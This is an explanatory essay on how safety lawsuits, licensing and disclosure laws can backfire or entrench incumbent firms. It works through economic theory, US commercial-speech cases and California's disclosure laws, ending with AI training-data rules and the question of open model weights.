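# How safety-motivated legal strategies can backfire by setting precedents that entrench incumbents

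## What does it mean for a safety law to backfire?

People who want safer products or technologies can sue a manufacturer, ask a legislature to require licenses, press for a duty to disclose risks, or urge an official to use an existing power. These actions usually leave behind a court ruling, a statute, or an official practice that others can use for their own ends, including the companies the advocates hoped to restrain. Some safety measures have ended up protecting the largest firms in an industry or obstructing later regulation. Precedent risk is the chance that the rule a legal action leaves behind will later work against the advocates' original goal.

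Many rules disappoint for reasons unrelated to precedent. The economist Bruce Yandle gives an example in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). American carmakers had to fit catalytic converters, which work properly only with unleaded gasoline. Some drivers bought leaded gasoline because it was cheaper, which ruined their converters and made their cars pollute more than cars with slightly modified engines would have. The rule's designers misjudged drivers, but nobody used the rule for another purpose.

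### How a legal decision outlives its occasion

A precedent, in the broad sense, is a past decision that shapes later ones. Court rulings are the most formal kind, though most lawsuits leave no precedent because the parties usually agree on the law and dispute only the facts. A precedent arises when they dispute the law itself and the court has to decide what it is. In common-law countries, such as the United States and England, later courts must then follow that decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that this duty holds even where the earlier court got the law wrong. Only a court with the power to overrule a mistaken ruling can set it aside, and such courts generally want more than a mistake before they act. Murrill (2018), writing for the Congressional Research Service, describes the Supreme Court as weighing stability against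 the need to correct rulings that rest on faulty reasoning, unworkable standards or outdated facts.

A ruling's scope is often unclear when the court issues it. In a well-known textbook case, a woman fell ill after drinking from an opaque bottle of ginger beer that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. That ruling might cover only drinks, anything people consume, any article for human use, or anything that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Later judges decide its scope from the court's reasoning as a whole. They can also "distinguish" the earlier case by pointing to a new fact and making a narrower ruling that would still support the earlier result. The person who sues over one bottle therefore does not control how broad the rule will be. Companies that expect many similar cases have good reason to care about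 its scope, and they often have more money to spend on influencing it.

A statute applies only in its own territory, but drafters elsewhere can copy it, including definitions, exemptions and thresholds that were chosen for local reasons. Similar laws can cover a country fairly quickly. Fourteen American states licensed barbers by 1910, and the economist George Stigler listed forty-six in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), using a 1952 survey. He did not trace how one state's law led to the next, so copying is a likely explanation but still a guess.

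Officials also treat their past decisions as reasons to act the same way again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that many institutions outside the courts regard their past decisions as constraints, whether or not the people now in charge agree with them. The law article *Mostly Unconstitutional* points out that judges, too, have to decide how much weight to give earlier decisions by the executive and the legislature. An agency that stretches a power once, for a good reason, therefore makes the next use easier, because its staff already have a procedure and its lawyers can cite an example.

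Practices of this kind can be hard to see from outside. American agencies must write general rules through a fairly open process in which affected groups can take part. Individual decisions to enforce or not to enforce get less scrutiny. Engstrom (2013) thinks in *Corralling Capture* that people who worry about industry influence should worry most about these small decisions.

### Why a company might want regulation

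An incumbent is a company already established in a market when a rule takes effect. Entrenchment is a lasting increase in how hard it is to enter that market or displace its leading firms. Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which then gets most of the benefit. Most economists in the 1960s had seen regulation as a remedy for market failures, and would not have expected incumbents to welcome it.

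Stigler asked why US oil refiners had sought import quotas instead of a cash subsidy. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, and he estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. His answer was that new refiners would have entered the business to share a cash subsidy, whereas the quotas kept the gains among existing ones. He drew from this the hypothesis that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He also listed other policies that industries seek from government, including subsidies, price-fixing and measures against substitute products, such as butter producers' efforts to suppress margarine. Voters allow such policies because each voter loses very little. An ordinary person would lose more in time and money by learning about the oil quota and organizing against it than they lose to the quota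 itself.

Federal licensing of trucking was one of his better examples. Between 1944 and 1959, firms filed roughly 43,000 new applications for operating certificates, but the number of carriers fell from about 21,000 to under 16,000, even though freight grew greatly.

Other parts of Stigler's evidence are weaker. He found that states set stricter weight limits on trucks where railroads ran short hauls and so faced the most competition from trucks, and he took this as a sign of railroad influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, suggest that safety could also explain the pattern, because states with long rail hauls tend to be sparsely populated, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people on empty roads. They add that his emphasis on barriers to entry is hard to reconcile with the sweeping deregulation of airlines, trucking and telecommunications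 soon afterwards, and that industry fought much of the period's new environmental and consumer regulation.

A rule can benefit an industry as a whole without entrenching its leading firms. People who cite Stigler's article against safety rules tend to overlook that the oil quotas it describes favored small refiners. The smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8 percent. Stigler thought this was typical, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

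Yandle added the moral advocates. When he reviewed proposed federal regulations in the late 1970s, he expected companies to oppose costly rules, but found that some were afraid he would get rid of them. He explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support the same laws because they have no legal competition on Sundays. The two groups need not meet or approve of each other. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can repeat in public, and the regulators are content because a flat ban is easy to administer.

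Yandle thought rules with this double support were especially hard to undo, because a reformer has to defeat both groups at once. But he did not think they were permanent, and noted that saloons were still open, usually even on Sundays. New technology, population shifts, changes in costs or new information can each break up the coalition behind a rule.

The Baptists get what they wanted if people drink less on Sundays than they would have with the bars open, even though the bootleggers profit. By that standard, the law backfires only if illegal sales fully replace the lost legal ones, or if the bootleggers' profits buy them enough influence to block the next temperance measure.

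### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a rule that costs a company money can leave it better off. Antitrust lawyers had concentrated on predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals quit, but this is expensive and the reward is uncertain. Raising rivals' costs is often cheaper and profitable at once, because a rival with higher costs sells less and the large firm can raise its price or take the customers. This works even if no rival leaves the market, and it can be irreversible. Salop and Scheffman's examples include product standards and other government regulations, and they note that a mandatory standard may shut out competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

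Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. Suppose a rule raises the dominant firm's average cost per unit by A and the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) by M, and does not change what buyers want. The dominant firm comes out ahead if

M / A > 1 + e / ((1 − s) × f)

where s is the dominant firm's market share, e measures how sharply buyers cut back when the price rises, and f measures how sharply the small firms expand when it does. Take a dominant firm with half the market, and let e equal f. The right-hand side is then 3, so a rule that costs the dominant firm one dollar a unit must raise its rivals' marginal cost by more than three dollars. With 80 percent of the market the figure is six, since few rivals remain whose sales the firm could take over. If buyers will not cut back at all, anything above one dollar is enough.

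So a rule has to hurt small firms more than large ones by a wide enough margin, and how wide depends on the market. One-time costs don't change marginal cost, but if they are large they can push some small firms out and deter others from entering. The model also measures welfare only as the gains of buyers and sellers, so it leaves out harm to bystanders, which many safety rules are meant to prevent.

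### Three outcomes that people confuse

A safety rule can work and still reduce competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory. Drug companies must prove that a new drug is safe and effective, which large established firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to exit. Someone who cares mostly about safety might accept both trade-offs. A critic who says either law backfired would also have to show that the loss of competitors made drugs or banks more dangerous, or made later protections harder to win.

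Regulatory capture is a different problem, in which an industry bends a rule or the agency governing it toward its own interests after the rule has passed. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think observers diagnose it far too readily. They ask anyone alleging capture to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and that the industry intended this shift and did enough to cause a good part of it. They also note that much recent capture is very different from the kind Stigler described. In what they call corrosive capture, firms get a rule weakened or its enforcement relaxed, which can save money for every company in the industry, large or small, and need not entrench anyone.

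Finally, someone can use a rule against its purpose even if its text never changes. A letter from 1892 shows how this resembles capture and how it differs. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal supervisor of railroads. He expected the commission to take the railroads' view more as it got older, which is a forecast of capture. But he also thought the commission was already useful to the railroads, because its existence satisfied the public demand for supervision and so protected them from harsher laws. That second benefit did not depend on any commissioner changing his mind. Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter records a prediction by an observer with a stake in the outcome, and does not prove that the commission behaved that way.

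They also give a more recent example of federal authority limiting a state protection. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators issued rulings that preempted, or overrode, state mortgage laws for national banks and federal thrifts.

### Compared with what?

Legal action backfires when it leaves its advocates further from their goal than they would probably have been without it. Engstrom calls the equivalent question about capture a "difficult counterfactual inquiry", partly because almost any policy can seem to serve the public interest. Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggests inferring the public interest from the statutes that Congress has passed. The standard for judging backfire is a little easier to find, since advocates usually state their goals.

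Without a given legal action, the market would rarely have been left untouched. If one group had not sued, another might have brought a weaker case, the legislature might have stepped in, or the industry might have consolidated anyway. Engstrom similarly argues that taking power away from agencies because industry influences them may not help, since congressional committees and courts face much the same pressures. He also reports that solid evidence for the classic kind of capture is surprisingly scarce, and that widely scattered interests often beat concentrated ones.

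The comparison also affects what to do next. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when industry influence has reduced a rule's benefits but the public is still better off than with no rule, and strong when the public would be better off if the rule were dropped or entirely replaced. They suspect that some weak capture is very common. If they are right, the usual response to a disappointing safety law should be to repair it.

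An incumbent's support for a rule is not enough to show that the rule backfired. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to the US Senate an agency that would license AI systems. Yandle, in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, suggested that Altman might be both a Baptist and a bootlegger, but allowed that his appeal might be altruistic. The free-market R Street Institute argues that AI safety advocates can end up serving large developers without intending to. The worry is reasonable, but R Street argues from theory and motive, and cites no AI rule that has already shut out a competitor. It also describes a market in which the lead has passed among five or six companies. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* noted in 2023 that challengers were also asking the government to intervene.

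The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the federal standard for cotton dust in workplaces once they had complied with it, and concluded that they now valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the difficulty of changing American law, or public support would also explain why the firms stopped asking. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know whether new mills would have opened under a looser standard, and how much more dust their workers would have breathed.

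## How can a court ruling won for the public come to shield companies?

In the early 1970s, Virginia law made it unprofessional conduct for a pharmacist to advertise prescription drug prices. The antibiotic tetracycline cost from $1.20 to $9.00 in one part of the state, and patients had no easy way to compare prices. The ban fits Stigler's account of regulation that benefits the industry it governs, because a new pharmacy could not announce its lower prices and customers had little reason to leave the one they knew. Virginia defended the ban as a safety measure.

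A consumer council, the state's labor federation and a woman who took prescription drugs every day sued. Alan Morrison argued their case before the Supreme Court and won, representing the litigation group of Public Citizen, a consumer organization founded by Ralph Nader. Over the next 35 years, an electric utility, tobacco companies and firms that sell data to drug makers used the same doctrine to challenge rules meant to conserve energy, discourage children from smoking and hold down the cost of medicine. In late 2026, an AI developer was asking a federal appeals court to block a disclosure law on First Amendment grounds.

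### A right to hear about prices

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. In 1942 the Supreme Court held that it did not restrict the regulation of purely commercial advertising. The consumers' lawyers needed the Court to abandon that view. None of their clients was an advertiser, so they argued that a patient has a right to receive information that a pharmacist is willing to give.

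In 1976, seven U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with consumers who had challenged Virginia's ban on advertising prescription drug prices, in *Va. Pharmacy Bd. v. Va. Consumer Council*. Virginia, whose pharmacy board was responsible for drug safety and public confidence in the profession, feared that price competition would push careful pharmacists to cut corners or drive them out of business. The justices answered that the state could enforce professional standards directly, but could not protect patients by keeping them ignorant of prices. States could still ban misleading advertisements and require warnings and disclaimers to prevent deception.

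The consumers had already won in a lower court when the board appealed. If the board had accepted its defeat, the decision would have had little force outside Virginia. People who bring a case to solve a local problem can end up making national law because the losing side appeals.

The justices anticipated some of the possible consequences. As Hudson (2009) recounts in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council, Inc. (1976)*, Chief Justice Burger wrote separately to say that states could still prohibit advertising by doctors and lawyers, though his assurance about lawyers held for only a year. Justice Stewart also wrote separately, to explain why the ruling did not threaten laws against deceptive advertising. Justice Rehnquist, the only dissenter, warned that the ruling would open the way for "active promotion of prescription drugs, liquor, cigarettes, and other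 products".

### Electricity, tobacco and drug marketing

The Court settled on a general test four years later, in *Central Hudson* (1980). New York's utility regulator had ordered electric companies to stop advertising that encouraged people to use electricity, because the country was short of fuel. To decide whether a restriction on commercial speech is lawful, the Court asks four questions:

1. Does the speech concern a lawful activity, and is it free of deception? If not, the government may ban it.
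2. Is the government's interest substantial?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
4. Does it restrict no more speech than necessary?

New York's order passed the first three parts of the test but failed the last, because it also stopped utilities from promoting equipment that would have saved energy. The utility that won had a monopoly in its territory. The regulator had suggested that a monopolist's advertising has little value to its customers, but the Court disagreed.

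Later cases made the fourth question easier for governments to satisfy. A government need not choose the mildest rule that would work, but the rule must fit its purpose reasonably well, and the government must have considered with some care how much the rule would restrict speech. In *Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001), the Court found that Massachusetts had not done this. The state's attorney general had banned outdoor advertising of cigars and smokeless tobacco within 1,000 feet of a school or playground, which the manufacturers calculated was around 90 percent of the land in the state's three largest cities. The Court accepted that the state had a strong interest in protecting children and that advertising affects how much they smoke, but held that the ban kept too much lawful information from adults. It also struck down a rule against placing indoor advertisements lower than five feet from the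 floor, reasoning that small children could still see higher ones by looking up. It upheld a rule that made shops keep tobacco behind the counter, because that rule regulated a sales practice rather than a message.

*Lorillard* weakened a safety measure but did not obviously entrench any company. Advertising bans may even help the leading brands, because smokers already know them, while a new brand needs advertising to become known.

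The Supreme Court went further in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). American pharmacies keep records of what each doctor prescribes. Data companies buy these records, and drug makers' salespeople use them to decide which doctors to visit and what to tell them. Vermont thought this led doctors to prescribe expensive branded drugs, so it barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug makers from using them for marketing, unless the doctor consented. Six justices struck the law down, objecting that Vermont had singled out one use and one kind of speaker, since researchers and insurers could still have the same records. The three dissenters thought the law was ordinary business regulation and that judges should have left it to the legislature.

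So a doctrine that began with patients looking for cheaper drugs had come to protect the marketing of expensive ones. The Court also said in *Sorrell* that creating and sharing information is speech, which matters a good deal to companies whose products are made from data.

Morrison assessed the case in a 2017 essay titled *No Regrets (Almost)*. He is not a neutral judge of his own case, but his view is easy to defend. A year before the pharmacy ruling, the Court had protected a newspaper advertisement for an abortion service, so its view of advertising was changing anyway. If Public Citizen had stayed out, a utility or tobacco company would probably have brought the question to the Court, and patients might have waited longer to see prices. The pharmacy case did not undermine its own goal, but it made other goals, including tobacco control, harder to reach. The people this harmed were mostly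 not the people who had wanted cheaper prescriptions.

### Forced disclosure is a different matter, usually

Morrison also thinks the doctrine has little bearing on laws that require companies to disclose information. The reasoning of the 1976 decision supports his view. The justices protected advertising because it gives people information, and disclosure rules give them more.

The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Zauderer* (1985). Ohio had disciplined a lawyer for advertisements that promised injured women they would owe no fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Court held that an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding such facts. A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to the state's purpose and not unduly burdensome. States can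 meet this standard much more easily than the *Central Hudson* test.

It remained unclear whether *Zauderer* covered only disclosures that correct a deception. The American Meat Institute, a trade association, raised the question by challenging mandatory labels that told shoppers where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. In *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), the full federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the institute and held that *Zauderer* also covers disclosures that serve other purposes, such as informing people who care where their meat comes from. Congress repealed the labeling requirement for beef and pork the next year, after Canada and Mexico won a trade dispute over it. The ruling remained in force, so the meat industry's lawsuit left other industries with a worse precedent for challenging disclosure rules.

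Regulators have won other cases on similar grounds. One appeals court upheld a radiation notice that Berkeley, California, required mobile phone sellers to provide. Another held in 2024 that graphic warnings on cigarette packs were factual enough to satisfy the First Amendment.

A disclosure law is fairly secure when it requires a company to state plain facts about its own product, but less so when it concerns other people's conduct or something the public is arguing over. In 2015 the Washington court rejected part of a rule on minerals from war zones in central Africa, which would have made companies state that their products had "not been found" free of any link to the conflict. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a notice that California required pregnancy clinics to post, because the notice concerned abortion and services that other people provided. The Court added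 that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

### Who decides which cases make law

Public Citizen chose its case, but most people who sue a company don't think about precedent at all. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), Marc Galanter argued that this tilts the law in favor of litigants who do. He distinguished repeat players, such as insurers and prosecutors, from "one-shotters", such as accident victims. A repeat player expects many similar cases and has little at stake in any one of them, so it can think about the long run and cares about the rule a case sets as well as the result.

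Since most disputes end in settlement, a repeat player can settle the cases likely to produce an unfavorable rule and fight or appeal those likely to produce a favorable one. A one-shotter doesn't expect to return to court, and will usually take money over a chance to set a favorable precedent. Galanter therefore expected precedents to skew toward repeat players, even if every judge is fair.

Suppose that a firm faces a $1 million lawsuit that raises a new legal question, and expects 99 more like it. At present it has a 20 percent chance of losing each of the later cases. An adverse ruling on the new question would raise that to 50 percent, which would cost the firm

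99 × $1 million × (0.50 − 0.20) = $29.7 million.

If the firm sees a 60 percent chance of an adverse ruling, its expected loss is 0.6 × $29.7 million, or about $17.8 million. To avoid that loss, it would be worth paying up to $17.8 million more than what is at stake in the test case itself. The plaintiff can win at most $1 million in court, so a $2 million offer would tempt almost anyone who cared only about the money, and the firm would still save most of the $17.8 million.

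This assumes that a favorable ruling would gain the firm nothing. Suppose instead that such a ruling would cut the chance of losing each later case from 20 percent to 10, which is worth $9.9 million. The extra value of settling then falls to about $13.9 million. With these numbers, and leaving aside legal fees and the amount at stake in the first case, the firm should settle if it puts the chance of an adverse ruling above 25 percent and has reason to continue to judgment if it puts the chance lower.

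Settling is also worth less to a company if another plaintiff will soon raise the same question. If a court would decide it ten cases later with the same odds, settling only delays the ruling, which is worth about $1.8 million to the firm. This is probably why companies work hardest to avoid a ruling when few other people have the money or the evidence to seek one.

Galanter called his essay speculative, and his evidence for selective litigation is weak. He reported that the US government appealed to the Supreme Court in only a tenth of the cases it could have, while its opponents appealed in nearly half. But the government won about 70 percent of its appeals, and appellants in general won about two-thirds, so selectivity seems to have helped only a little. The government had a larger advantage over other litigants in cases that its opponents had appealed, where it couldn't choose whether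 to take part. A better example is his account of car manufacturers and their dealers. A federal law allowed dealers to sue over bad faith, but few of the suits threatened a manufacturer with significant damages. The manufacturers could afford to keep litigating until they got favorable interpretations of the law, while a dealer's lawyer might be working for a share of the winnings.

He noted some complications. A company's lawyers may fight a case the company should settle, because approving a large payment is bad for their careers. And where plaintiffs' lawyers talk to one another, as they did in car accident cases, a settlement can work as a kind of precedent. In AI, Anthropic's 2025 settlement with book authors ended a case before an appeals court could rule, but other copyright lawyers learned how much the company paid.

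Advocacy groups are repeat players too, and can use the same tactics if they have the money and their clients agree. In the clearest example, from 1997, the Supreme Court was about to hear the case of a white teacher in Piscataway, New Jersey. To keep its staff diverse, the school board had laid her off instead of an equally senior Black colleague. Civil rights groups expected a damaging ruling on affirmative action, so they raised most of the $433,500 that the board paid to settle. The Court did not take up affirmative action again until 2003, when it upheld one university program and struck down another.

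When a company challenges a state law, the state attorney general can't pay it to drop the case and usually has to defend whatever the legislature passed. The company can choose which law to challenge, and it will prefer one that is badly drafted or politically awkward. If it wins, the ruling may also apply to better laws.

### Reports on hate speech and reports on carbon

California's AB 587 was a good target for a legal challenge by X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company. The 2022 law required large platforms to post their terms of service and report to the state attorney general twice a year. They had to explain in each report whether and how they defined six categories of content, including hate speech and disinformation, and what they did about each.

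In September 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with X in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. California had described the reports as factual and uncontroversial, but the judges thought the reports would compel a company to reveal its opinions on contentious issues (quoted in Goldman 2024, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*). They therefore treated the reports as noncommercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. It requires a government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule.

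The ruling left California some options. According to MediaPost's *Court Sides With Musk*, the judges suggested that a company could disclose whether it moderated certain kinds of speech without having to define them, or could publish a sample of the posts it had removed. They also left the duty to post terms of service in force, though Goldman thought this duty also had serious constitutional defects.

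On November 9, 2026, the same court had to apply similar distinctions to carbon emissions. California had enacted two climate disclosure laws in 2023, the first of their kind in any state (Stempel 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report emissions from their own operations (Scope 1), the energy they buy (Scope 2), and their suppliers and customers (Scope 3). SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report the financial risks that climate change poses to them. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued.

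A divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld Scope 1 and 2 reporting for now and blocked the rest. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority's comparison of Scope 1 and 2 figures to "product warnings in capital markets". These figures are facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. The judges applied intermediate scrutiny to them, a test much like *Central Hudson*'s, and did not decide whether the easier *Zauderer* standard could apply. Scope 3 figures describe what other companies do, so the judges applied strict scrutiny to them.

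SB 261 failed for another reason. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the law would have required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should influence their strategy. The judges regarded these predictions and judgments as subjective opinions on a contested political issue.

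Evidence also mattered. The majority credited studies finding that emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent where companies had to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions. California had no such evidence for Scope 3, and it failed to show that companies that talked about the climate routinely misled people.

The appeals court judged only what is likely to happen at trial, because the businesses had asked for a preliminary injunction, which suspends a law while the case continues. WilmerHale considered further review likely. A lower court must also decide whether SB 253 can stand without its Scope 3 provision. If it can't, California could lose the reports that the appeals court approved. A legislature that adds an ambitious requirement to a modest one may put both at risk.

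### The fight over training data

The law now before the Ninth Circuit is AB 2013, which California enacted in 2024. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the data they used to train any system they offer to Californians. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists some of the summary's twelve topics, including where the data came from, how much there is, whether the developer bought or licensed it, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. The law has no exemption for small companies.

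xAI, another Musk company, sued on December 29, 2025. It has since changed its name to SpaceXAI. Its main argument is that California is compelling it to speak, and that the court should therefore apply strict scrutiny. It also argues that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation. Even a partial account of its sources, it says, could tell rivals what data to collect.

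California replies that these are factual disclosures about a product that help people compare systems and guess what biases each might have. It adds that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. LawAI, an AI law research organization, notes that *Zauderer* generally lets governments require disclosure of factual, uncontroversial information under the most lenient test.

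On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Bernal thought the summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. By November 28 the court had not published a decision, and developers still had to comply with the law.

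| Requirement | How the court saw it | Test | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 587: platforms' definitions of hate speech, disinformation and the like | Opinions on contentious issues | Strict | Ninth Circuit ruled against it in 2024 |
| SB 253: emissions from a company's own operations and energy | Facts that matter to investors | Intermediate | In force |
| SB 253: emissions of suppliers and customers | Other people's conduct | Strict | Probably unconstitutional |
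| SB 261: financial risks from climate change | Predictions and value judgments | Strict | Blocked |
| AB 2013: summaries of AI training data | Commercial speech (trial judge's view) | Intermediate | In force, appeal pending |

The climate decision should help California, since one Ninth Circuit panel must ordinarily follow another's published opinion, and most of AB 2013's topics are facts about what a developer has already done. xAI could answer that the judges tied emissions figures to investment decisions, and that few people choose a chatbot because of its training data. The summaries published so far don't make that second claim easy to rebut. OpenAI's summary, for example, lists broad sources such as public material, partnerships and users, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection.

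If the court upholds AB 2013 under *Zauderer*, most factual disclosure laws for AI will be fairly safe. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* points out that intermediate scrutiny would be worse for the state even if it won, because companies would have stronger grounds to sue over the next law and could delay it. Strict scrutiny could endanger nearly any disclosure law, including the transparency rules in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A ruling for xAI on vagueness or trade secrets would threaten other laws less, because it could defeat AB 2013 without settling whether the others are valid.

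Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low". His group joined the brief anyway because so much depends on the outcome. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) has the support of 28 scholars and civil society groups. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a separate brief, which argues that developers control what the public can learn about their systems and that disclosure laws can break that monopoly.

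This seems a sensible use of their effort. AB 2013 was not designed to prevent catastrophes, and many of its supporters cared about copyright or consumer information. But defending it now also protects SB 53, which requires the most advanced developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, because a ruling against the first law of a certain kind could be used against later ones.

SB 53 may be the harder law to defend. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, and those reports resemble disclosures of Scope 1 emissions because both state facts about a company's own operations. It also requires developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A company could say that these summaries resemble the climate-risk reports, since they involve predictions about a disputed subject. The state could reply that the company is describing tests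 of its own product and procedures it has chosen, and isn't being asked for its views on policy. The state would have the stronger argument when the summary describes what the company tested and found, and a weaker one if regulators insisted on an estimate of how likely a disaster is.

A win for xAI would not clearly entrench the largest developers. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply, so the company resisting the law is one of their challengers. A win would also spare small developers the paperwork, but secrecy about training data most benefits whoever has the best data. The harm to regulation would be more certain. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* notes that much litigation remains, whatever happens to this appeal.

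### Could the First Amendment protect model weights?

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. A developer can't recall weights once it has posted them, so some safety advocates want developers of the most capable models to get a license before publishing. If weights are speech, requiring a license would be a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from speaking until an official gives permission. Courts dislike prior restraints more than almost any other restriction on speech.

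The nearest precedents come from a case that many people regard as a public victory. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. The State Department classed it as a weapon and told him to apply for an export license. He sued with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that the program's source code was expression, and that the licensing system was unlawful because it gave officials too much discretion and gave applicants no prompt way to have a judge review a decision. The full court then withdrew that opinion and agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a court ruled again. The panel's ruling is therefore not binding precedent, although people often cite it as if it were.

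The panel had stressed that its holding was narrow. Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another. Weights are billions of numbers that a computer runs and nobody can read in the same way, so they look more like a machine than a text. An open-weight developer could point out that researchers do study weights and share what they learn, and quote *Sorrell* on the creation of information. No appeals court appears to have settled the question.

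*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) suggests how a court might compromise. A hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked DVDs. The federal appeals court in New York agreed that code is speech, but found that the law targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order to take the program down. If judges treated weights the same way, a government would have to show that dangerous capabilities are a real problem and that a license is a reasonable response. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market. It assumed that the First Amendment applied and found the government's national security reasons sufficient under intermediate scrutiny.

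Whether a licensing rule survived in court would depend on its details. In film censorship cases, the Supreme Court has required a short deadline, quick access to a judge, and proof from the government that it may suppress the film. If judges treated weights as fully protected speech, they would probably strike down a licensing rule that let an agency test a model indefinitely and refuse permission on a general feeling that it was unsafe. A rule with a deadline and a published list of dangerous capabilities would have a better chance.

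A broad ruling for open-weight developers would help challengers at least as much as incumbents, because a company that sells access to a model but keeps the weights on its own servers isn't publishing anything. Regulators would then have less power over released models, which nobody can take back, than over hosted models, which their owners can still correct or switch off.

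## Do compliance costs favor large firms?

A disclosure law that survives a court challenge still costs money to follow, and part of that cost is fixed, meaning it stays about the same whatever a company's sales. A startup needs much the same legal advice on California's training data law as OpenAI does.

If a safety law costs every company in an industry $2 million a year, a company with $10 million in revenue would spend 20 percent of it on compliance, which is more than most companies keep as profit. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02 percent.

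Other costs grow with a company's size. If a law requires an inspection of every unit sold, or one moderator for every million users, a large firm pays roughly in proportion to its size. Large firms also tend to have more products and operate in more places, so more rules apply to them. Whether a particular law favors large firms depends on how much of its cost is fixed and which firms it exempts.

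### How a fixed cost affects entry

A fixed compliance cost can stop new companies from starting even when every existing company, including the small ones, can stay in business. A founder who expects to spend $5 million developing a product and earn $6 million from it has reason to start, but not if a new law adds $2 million to the cost. If she had launched the product just before the law passed, she would already have spent the $5 million, and it would be worth paying the $2 million to keep earning most of the $6 million.

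A law can also affect new products earlier than existing ones. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) point out in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* that developers of new products will react as soon as they learn a law is coming, because they would earn much of their revenue after it takes effect. Owners of weak existing products can wait until the law takes effect. Fixed costs matter most when a firm has to pay them before it can sell anything, as makers of new tobacco products in the United States must.

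A fixed compliance cost leads founders to abandon projects that look unpromising. How much customers lose as a result depends on how well founders can predict which products will succeed. If they could predict accurately, customers would lose only products that hardly anyone wanted. If their forecasts are mostly guesswork, some of the abandoned projects would have become popular, and a few might have challenged the market leaders.

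Legislators can exempt small firms, but an exemption gives firms a reason to stay small. Suppose the $2 million law applies only to companies with at least $10 million in revenue, and that a company keeps 10 percent of its revenue as profit before compliance costs. When the company crosses the threshold, its profit of about $1 million becomes a loss of about $1 million. It then has to reach $30 million in revenue to earn $1 million again.

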